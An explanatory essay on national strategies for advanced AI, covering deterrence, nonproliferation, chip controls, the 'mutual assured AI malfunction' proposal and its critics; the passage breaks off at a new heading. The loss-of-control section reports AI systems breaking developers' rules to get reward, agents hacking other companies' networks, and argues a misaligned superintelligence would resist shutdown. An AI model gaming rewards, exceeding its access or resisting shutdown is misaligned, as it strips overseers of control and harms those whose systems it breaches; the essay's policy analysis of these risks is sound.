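# Deterrence, nonproliferation and control of critical inputs as national strategies for advanced AI

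## What does it mean to deter, contain or control advanced AI?

Since the 1940s, states have tried to manage nuclear weapons through deterrence, nonproliferation and the control of critical inputs. Some strategists now want governments to manage advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that does not yet exist and would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of the debate is about what the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, should do to each other or agree on before either builds superintelligence.

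Deterrence discourages a rival from doing something it could do by making it fear the consequences. Nonproliferation limits who has a dangerous capability. For AI, that mostly means keeping models that could help make a pathogen or cripple a power grid away from rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Input control restricts access to what is needed to build the capability. A state without enough specialised chips, for example, cannot train a leading model whatever it intends. The strategies overlap in practice. Export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, can both slow a great power and keep chips from a smaller buyer. But the strategies fail for different reasons. Deterrence can fail because a rival does not believe the threat, an embargo does little once the buyer finds another supplier, and a stolen copy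 of a model defeats nonproliferation however strong the threats and embargoes are.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates denial with a parked car whose owner has fitted an anti-theft device and left nothing valuable on the seats. The prison sentence for car theft is an example of punishment. Brookings' *Taiwan and the dangerous illogic of deterrence by denial* describes the same choice for the United States, which can try to convince China that an invasion of Taiwan would fail, or that even a successful one would do China more harm than good. Countries have tended to rely on punishment, according to the Atlantic Council (2021).

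A rough formula makes the difference easier to see. Suppose an act succeeds with probability *p*, brings a gain *G* if it succeeds, costs *c* to attempt, and draws retaliation that does harm *H* with probability *q*. The state considering it compares

*pG − c − qH*

with the value of leaving things as they are. Denial lowers *p*. Punishment raises *H* or *q*. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, points out a catch in denial: it works only if the attempt is not cheap. An attempt with one chance in a hundred is still worth making when the prize is worth more than a hundred times the price, and some ways of attacking an AI project cost the attacker very little. The catch in punishment is *q*. An attacker that expects to stay hidden, as many cyberattackers do, has little reason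 to fear retaliation. Mueller adds a third lever, which is to make the status quo more attractive through reassurance or shared benefits.

Deterrence here can be aimed at two different acts, which are easily confused. The first is a rival's bid for dominance. The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would sabotage any such bid, is meant to deter this. The second is a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Mueller's chapter discusses how a state can discourage such an attack on its own AI sector. The two aims conflict, because a state that hardens its data centres against attack also reduces its rivals' power to hold it back, which gives them more reason to worry.

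### What there is to attack, steal or withhold

A frontier AI project, one working at the limit of current ability, needs chips, data centres to house them, electricity to run them, and researchers. The chips supply processing power, which strategists call compute. The project produces model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Mueller lists much the same things as possible targets of a preventive attack, along with chip factories and investors.

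Training sets the model's weights. These start as arbitrary numbers, and the chips adjust them repeatedly to bring the model's output closer to what the developer rewards. At first, that is usually the next fragment of a text, and later it is the right answer to a problem or a finished task. Running the model uses the weights to produce answers without changing them.

Training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (word fragment) of training text, and running takes about two per weight for every token produced. Training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or about four weeks on 50,000 chips that each manage 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At one byte per weight,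 the finished model would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a single server with eight or so large chips could run a copy.

Training an advanced AI model is a large, slow process, but the trained model is small and can be copied quickly. Input control targets training. It also limits the model's use to some extent, because a state's stock of chips determines how many copies it can run at once.

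### The dangers

The first danger is that a rival gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that other states, even nuclear-armed ones, could not resist it. Some analysts imagine AI that finds and destroys an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence that stops every missile. People think such a lead could appear suddenly because of intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research and each generation builds the next. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe loops of this kind in software, chip quality and chip production capacity, and think that the coding agents now used in AI engineering are arguably an early stage.

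Recursion makes a small lead look dangerous because the leader's research speeds up first. Suppose two countries are six months apart, and research goes ten times as fast once AI systems do all of it. When the follower reaches that point, the leader will already have done six months of research at the faster speed, equal to five years at the old pace. The follower would still be six months behind on the calendar, but its military would face weapons and software five years ahead of its own, if the research turned into weapons that fast.

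Sceptics dispute that last condition. James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, argues that an idea must go through engineering, production and practice before it can be used in war, and that more intelligence does not remove those steps. He also doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, because no one can rehearse such a strike against the real opponent and the defender can respond with decoys, randomised movements or other ways of delivering a warhead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach AI milestones too close together for anyone to exploit the gap. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half of the respondents gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Fearon's argument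 seems strong on what AI could physically do to a nuclear arsenal, but less conclusive on what governments will fear. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

Fearon worries more about the second danger, misuse by rogue actors. If AI let anyone design and release a contagious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Great powers share an interest in preventing this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. How much AI adds to such a plot is disputed. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn wrote that it was uncertain whether the risk was real or hypothetical, and that more physics PhDs would also help countries get weapons of mass destruction.

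The third danger is that humans lose control of AI itself. Developers reward an AI's behaviour but cannot be sure which goals produced it. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that knowingly broke their developers' rules in pursuit of reward, citing, among other evidence, reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to resist a shutdown, which would thwart almost any goal. The three strategies address this danger least well. Chip controls and threats aimed at a rival do not restrain a state's own laboratories, and if they intensify the race, they may push those laboratories to cut corners. They reduce the danger only to the extent that they slow everyone down.

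### The Cold War models

The model for deterrence is mutual assured destruction, which the United States and the Soviet Union reached in the 1960s. Either could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other, largely because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. In the formula above, *H* was so large that even a small *q* was enough to deter an attack, so neither side had to be certain that the other would retaliate.

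The model for nonproliferation is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. In the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, this prospect drew the two superpowers into a tacit partnership. Under the treaty, states that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise never to acquire one. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties, including the nuclear powers, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. NTI's *NPT Tutorial* counts 191 parties. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than McNamara's forecast implied for 1973.

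Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no one diverts civilian material to weapons. They can do this largely by bookkeeping, because a bomb needs a known quantity of material; the agency uses a figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium. The treaty's bargain is under strain. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and that those of 2015 and 2022 had also each broken down over a single regional issue. Six months after the 2026 conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over all three parts of the bargain: disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

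Input control has two precedents. The first is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members, now 48 governments, agree on common conditions for selling nuclear material and equipment, and each enforces them through its own law. The second is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies kept computers, machine tools and other militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and China between 1949 and 1994. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes Russia and China, tries to stop the spread of one weapon, whereas CoCom was one bloc's effort to hold back another's military and industrial strength in general. American chip controls on China look much more like CoCom, though people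 often defend them in the language of nonproliferation.

Nuclear nonproliferation may have depended on deterrence coming first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw a benefit in stopping further spread. If so, states should not expect an NPT for AI while one of them still hopes to win outright.

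### Where AI differs from a bomb

AI is useful for nearly everything, and no line that outsiders can check separates a model that plans deliveries from one that plans an air campaign. Nuclear technology has such a line, because a country can run power reactors on imported fuel without ever enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States has arrangements based on that distinction with nearly 50 countries, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The lack of such a line also makes AI harder to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could tolerate the IAEA because a visit to a power plant revealed little about their conventional forces, whereas inspectors who wanted to verify what a leading AI model is for would probably have to see military and commercial secrets: its algorithms, training data and plans for its use.

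Governments built the first nuclear bombs, but the leading AI models come from private companies that make money by spreading them widely. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which are software and spread at little cost once someone releases the weights. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. They regard the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Chips come closest to such an input because very few firms can make the best ones, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. AI inspectors also have no threshold comparable to the 8 kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards.

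AI also has no clear equivalent of a first nuclear detonation. Horowitz and Kahn observe that one crude bomb changes a country's standing overnight, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, though they allow that superintelligence might be an exception. Several works in Hatz's review add that Hiroshima left the world agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons, and that nothing comparable has happened with AI. The lack of a clear event complicates deterrence in particular, because a state has to tie its threat to a red line, an act it has signalled it will answer with force, sabotage or another penalty. Drawing a red line at a nuclear test is fairly easy, since seismometers detect the explosion. Intelligence recursion might begin less visibly, when a laboratory hands one more task from its researchers to its machines.

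## How is deterrence by threatened sabotage supposed to work?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They want the great powers to deter each other from bids for AI dominance through MAIM, to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and to go on competing in fields such as chip-making and drones.

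### Why a state would sabotage a rival's project

The argument starts with a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, if the rival keeps control of the system, it could turn it against everyone else, and if it loses control, the system endangers every state. The watching state therefore doesn't have to settle whether anyone can control a superintelligence to know that it is in danger. Promises would not reassure it much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

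Proponents expect the danger to come from intelligence recursion. *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) gives the example of a company with about 200 human researchers that starts running 100,000 AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person. At face value, that is the labour of 10 million people, or 50,000 times what the company had before, though a shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the gain. A rival that waited to see the results might not get another chance to act.

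The second premise is that large AI projects are easy to find and easy to break. Hendrycks thinks nobody could repeat the Manhattan Project in secret today, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice several hundred leading researchers going missing. Data centres are also exposed to attack. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). But those were commercial sites in small Gulf states, and a strike inside the United States or China would carry a very different risk.

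A simple inequality brings out the logic. Suppose the project, left alone, has a probability *r* of producing superintelligence. The rival then keeps control with probability *k*, which costs the watching state *D*, or loses control, which costs it *C*. Sabotage costs *S*, including whatever the rival does in return. If sabotage is certain to work, it pays when

*r*[*kD* + (1 − *k*)*C*] > *S*

When *D* and *C* are about equally ruinous, *k* hardly matters. An operation whose expected harm to the saboteur is a hundredth of that loss makes sense as soon as *r* exceeds 1%, while an air strike whose expected harm is half the loss makes sense only when *r* exceeds 50%. One would therefore expect states to try spying and covert interference long before they fire missiles.

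The last step is that a government that expects rivals to sabotage its project has less reason to start it. In the earlier formula for a state considering a risky act, *pG − c − qH*, the threat of sabotage lowers *p*, the chance of success. MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial. Critics doubt that a low chance of success would stop a government that thinks world dominance, or its own survival, is at stake.

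### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible interventions on a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which tells a state what its rival is building and where. The second is covert sabotage, hidden interference that makes a training run fail or produce a disappointing model. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The third rung is overt cyberattacks on a data centre or the services it depends on, and the fourth is physical strikes on facilities. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

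Hendrycks thinks physical strikes are unnecessary because cheaper methods would work. He wants the United States to get better at spying on foreign AI projects and disrupting them with cyberattacks, so that it never has to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states also use the ladder to communicate, applying gradually stronger interventions to show a rival that they are increasingly alarmed and willing to go further. Covert sabotage is poorly suited to this. A training run that fails for no apparent reason delays the rival, but its engineers may blame a bug. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need attribution, because a government that expects its project to fail has reason to hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible. Unattributed sabotage can therefore discourage a project, but it is less useful for showing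 a rival which of its actions provoked the sabotage.

### Why the authors think protection would come too late

A state that wanted superintelligence could try to make its project impossible to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this would not work in time. No defence can reliably protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest data centres give off so much heat that cooling them below ground would be a serious engineering problem, and replacing the chips later would be harder. Rivals could interfere throughout the years of construction or threaten other assets before the site opened.

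A bunker would not protect against insiders or hackers. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks estimates that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American laboratories, and says that Beijing could put pressure on them through relatives at home. He does not claim that these researchers are spies, but he thinks the laboratories would lose much of their workforce if they dismissed them or required everyone to have a security clearance. The supply chain for the best chips is another weak point, which Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block for months or years.

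These obstacles matter because the project is in a race. A state might overcome most of them with enough time and money, but money spent on concrete, guards and vetting can't be spent on chips and research. The argument is therefore about the next several years. It would weaken if security became cheaper, or if a government got so far ahead that it could accept the delay.

### Keeping the standoff stable

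Mutual vulnerability could easily lead to war by mistake, and "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several measures to prevent this. The first is to make the escalation ladder common knowledge. If each side knows in advance which steps the other might take and why, it is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a general war.

A second measure is to build large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the easiest way to stop a data centre is often to cut off its electricity. If the same power plant supplies a city, he said, the attack harms far more people and provokes a much angrier response. He compares this measure with the Cold War idea of aiming missiles at military bases and sparing cities.

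The third measure is for states to agree not to harden their AI projects against each other. It is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences. A country with reliable defences could have struck first without fearing retaliation, so both countries were safer if neither had them. In the same way, a data centre that nobody could sabotage would free its owner to seek dominance, and even rumours of one could push a rival into acting early. This advice applies to superpowers. Hendrycks and his co-authors still want model weights kept from terrorists, which means security good enough to stop a small group but not a major intelligence service.

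The fourth is transparency. Inspections would let a state check its suspicions without relying on spies, and the threat of sabotage would give its rival a reason to let the inspectors in. The precedent is the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which members allowed each other's unarmed aircraft to fly over their territory and take photographs. The paper suggests that AI systems could inspect an AI project on site and report only whether it kept to the agreed limits, though that technology is still immature.

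The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020. But the missile treaty held for thirty years, and Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to work for only some years, until states can move to a regime that is easier to verify.

Inspections would also help with the fifth measure, which is to separate destabilising projects from ordinary ones, so that a data centre used to answer customers' questions does not become a target. Hendrycks prefers to judge projects by what their models can do. The great powers would all fear terrorists using AI with expert skill in virology, so they would have more reason to cooperate than to attack each other over it. AI that could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers would be far more likely to provoke sabotage.

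The clearest red line in the proposal is intelligence recursion, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. They think a red line can be inexact at first. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one seems willing to test where the threshold lies. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat tied to something as vague as "AGI" would not work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks, but people disagree about what would count.

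### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks chose the name MAIM to recall mutual assured destruction, but he says the resemblance is loose. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds. The state doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike, and it threatens to destroy the rival's project rather than its population.

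The threat of sabotage has one advantage over the threat of nuclear retaliation, which is that a state has a direct interest in carrying it out, because sabotage removes the danger itself. Retaliation cannot undo the damage once enemy missiles have landed, so an attacker might hope that the victim's leaders would see no point in it. But a state that relies on sabotage has to see the danger in time. A submarine crew can retaliate after an attack, whereas a state that learns of a superintelligence only after its completion has probably missed its chance to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses this difficulty.

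Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM pre-emption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists usually call a strike pre-emptive if the enemy is about to attack and preventive if the danger is more distant. The Center for AI Safety's own newsletter writes of preventive sabotage, which seems more accurate while a project is still months or years from its goal. The distinction matters because other governments accept a claim of self-defence more readily when an attack is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja try to answer this by arguing that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war.

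### A description and a recommendation

MAIM refers to both a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is that states already have the motive and the means to disable each other's most threatening AI projects. The normative claim is that they should preserve and manage this condition. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the name for the condition itself, which it calls the default. In their later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as unstructured pre-emption and use the name mostly for the more orderly regime they want to build from it. A critic who says that MAIM is dangerous may therefore be attacking the recommendation or just describing the world that its proponents think already exists.

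The descriptive claim is partly a forecast. In March 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet. States do seem to have the means for sabotage, since great powers already spy on and hack each other. It is less clear that governments see a rival's AI project as a threat to their survival, or that they expect sabotage and hold back because of it. The enormous sums that American and Chinese companies are spending on AI suggest that fear of sabotage has not restrained them much so far.

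Someone could also accept the description of deterrence by sabotage but reject the recommendation that the United States agree to leave its AI sector exposed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) agree that an all-out race towards AGI is dangerous, and they also draw on the Cold War. But they want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI sector more resilient.

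### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defend MAIM largely by comparing it with three alternatives. The first is a hands-off approach, in which governments don't require safety tests or restrict chip sales or the release of model weights. Its supporters say that regulation would slow American companies and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that some attacks, especially those that use pathogens or target critical infrastructure, are much easier to carry out than to stop, and that a hands-off approach would make the tools for them available to anyone.

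The second is a voluntary moratorium, now or once models show dangerous abilities. The paper argues that armed forces want exactly those abilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The idea has since gained some political support. After AI models broke into other companies' networks during tests in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a halt to AI development, and a separate bill would require an emergency "kill switch" (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*). Even if an American law bound American companies, China's restraint would still be voluntary. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to enforce such a pause, because states that can detect and disable a forbidden project have less need to trust each other.

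The third is a monopoly, in which one country builds superintelligence first and then sets the terms for everyone else. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Hendrycks says this was the leading strategy before he proposed his own, and he considers it extremely escalatory. It assumes that China would let the project grow and then accept American terms. He adds that the United States could not count on winning because the two countries' models are so close in quality. He does not rule out superintelligence permanently, and suggests that states might later accept a joint project with clear sharing of the benefits.

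The case against a monopoly is the strongest of the three, because it assumes only that a nuclear-armed state will resist being overpowered. The case against a moratorium is weaker as an argument for MAIM, because MAIM's more stable forms also depend on inspections and agreed limits. If those become possible, so does a verified pause.

### What governments have made of it

Most of the evidence on official reactions is indirect. Shortly after publication, Hendrycks, a co-author, said he had been presenting the paper in Washington, including at the Eisenhower building, where much of the White House staff works. By his account, the reception was good among national security officials who took AI seriously and slower in Congress. He said the aim was to have a plan "lying around" for when AI becomes a more urgent concern for leaders.

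By the end of 2025 the idea had become a familiar position in the American debate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025), described opinion as ranging from support for an AGI Manhattan Project to support for military pre-emption resembling nuclear deterrence. It objected to treating this split as a quarrel between optimists and doomers.

The same think tank, CNAS, went further in August 2026. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama White House, recommended that the US government rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it. He also wanted the government to prepare to steal the technology if China got it first. The Star reports that he wanted officials to consider options including strikes on Chinese data centres, even before China had AGI, and that he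 acknowledged the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea of striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

Stokes's advice resembles the lower half of MAIM's escalation ladder, but with only the United States acting to stop China. MAIM would also require Washington to leave its own projects open to Chinese sabotage and to accept limits on them. It would be much harder to persuade an American government, and probably a Chinese one, to accept those terms.

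Official diplomacy has proceeded separately. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. A few weeks later, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, still saw little sign of an arms control agreement. A government could be secretly preparing to sabotage foreign AI projects, and intelligence agencies have good reason to keep such plans secret. But the regime that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend requires each side to know what the other would do and why, which is impossible if the plans stay secret.

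## Would the threat of sabotage stop a determined rival?

Most critics of MAIM accept that a state would be alarmed to see a rival getting close to superintelligence, but they doubt that a threat of sabotage would make the rival stop. David Abecassis gives the most systematic version of this doubt in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI does not object to coercion as such. In 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries that had agreed on a halt should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

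Abecassis takes seven conditions from the general theory of deterrence:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the state is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
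7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

The first three conditions are about red lines, the next two about credibility, and the last two about costs and gains. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Abecassis and several other critics.

### Where to draw the red line

Abecassis considers red lines MAIM's main weakness. The proposed line is intelligence recursion, and he thinks a state that waits for it will have almost no time to act. AI that writes software without help, which everyone accepts, is only a short step from AI that designs its own successors. If the recursion then moves fast, a rival has to notice it and respond faster than he thinks any intelligence service could.

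He also expects states to approach the line gradually, in steps that each seem too small to fight over, which strategists call salami slicing. This is awkward for MAIM. Suppose AI does its share of the research instantly, people do the rest at their old speed, and chips are never the bottleneck. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times as fast at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation, so a line drawn at full automation would let a state speed up its research enormously without crossing it. A line at 90% would be safer, but someone would have to measure AI's share of the work.

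An earlier line based on model capabilities has other problems. A developer that sets out to build the best programming model will probably also produce a model that is better at AI research, even if it doesn't intend to. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after its main training. Abecassis would therefore move the line much further back, to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

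Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to last months or years, which would leave time to act. If it were faster, they say, the inspections set up to detect it could be used to enforce earlier lines. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines, citing the American warnings about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the many laws that constrain people despite relying on vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has defined what a jet must do to be shot down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would not respond.

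These examples show that a state can be vague about how it will respond. But a blackout or a jet in foreign airspace is a distinct event, and both sides know when it has happened. A laboratory that automates a little more of its research each month may not know that it has provoked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on talks between governments to resolve this uncertainty, and on mild sabotage as a warning if the talks failed.

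The proponents' statements show how hard it is to communicate which AI projects would cross the line. In their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that the United States must make clear that destabilising projects, "especially those aiming for superintelligence", will provoke retaliation. But according to the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, all the major American AI laboratories have said AGI or superintelligence is their goal. If China adopted the op-ed's wording, it could already claim a reason to attack.

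### AI research in 2026

No one has yet crossed the line that Hendrycks and Khoja draw at fully autonomous AI research. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, AI agents write code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and on some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

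A test by the research group Epoch AI also suggests that full automation is some way off. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, although the models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, and the results are early.

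Even so, AI seems to be speeding up research. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent months examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

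Anthropic has its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company will consider it met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has.

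Suppose China had made a doubling of speed its red line. METR's estimated range for Anthropic runs from well below that line to well above it, so even an evaluator with access to internal data and staff could not be certain whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

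A foreign government would usually know less than METR. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when one includes models that Anthropic uses internally, so someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed. Spies might obtain the internal figures, but they would have the same trouble interpreting them. Interpretation may also be getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

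AI researchers disagree about whether red lines would help. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. Of the two candidate lines, a doubling of research speed can at least be estimated, but it need not lead to superintelligence. Full recursion might well lead there, but a company could avoid the label by having one person approve each project.

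### Watching a rival's progress

Arnold's essay is mostly about the second condition, monitoring. He argues that MAIM relies too much on chips, compute and data centres, which are easy to count but may be a poor guide to how good a rival's models are. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies had on comparable models. DeepSeek attributed the savings partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. An agency that had only counted China's chips would have underestimated its AI capabilities.

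A state cannot observe a rival's algorithms by satellite, so it has to spy on the people who write them. In the United States, they work at a dozen or more laboratories, often at several sites. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China because security at Western laboratories is lax, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing open-weight models. An agent who learns how advanced a rival's models are may also learn how to build them, and the rival cannot tell whether the agent came to monitor its progress or to steal its methods. A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to spread false reports that its models are worse than they are.

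A state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines China buying large numbers of advanced chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival makes a real bid in one year out of 20, and that an intelligence agency is right 90% of the time whether or not there is a bid. Over 200 years, the agency would detect 9 of the 10 bids and raise 19 false alarms in the other 190 years, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

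False alarms cause needless attacks and also weaken deterrence. The threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to hold back only if holding back keeps it safe. If its ordinary data centres may be attacked anyway, it has less to lose by racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem in any AI race, and that without agreed rules, frightened states would be even more likely to act early on bad information. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, but it does not meet Abecassis's condition, because a state still cannot enforce a limit if it cannot see whether a rival has crossed it.

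Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow them. Abecassis thinks this is circular. A state needs a credible threat to get inspectors in, but the threat is credible only if the state can already see when the rival crosses the line. The only way out he identifies is to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He calls this a kind of blackmail that states would have good reason to resist.

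Hendrycks and Khoja think a regime can start with ordinary spying and rough red lines, and add inspections later. They also treat refusing inspection and building heavy fortifications as evidence of hostile intent. This partly resolves the circularity, because a refusal is easy to observe. But a state can have innocent reasons to refuse. Anthropic would not let METR publish evidence that might help competitors, and it would hardly want to show it to Chinese inspectors.

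### Whether sabotage stops a project or delays it

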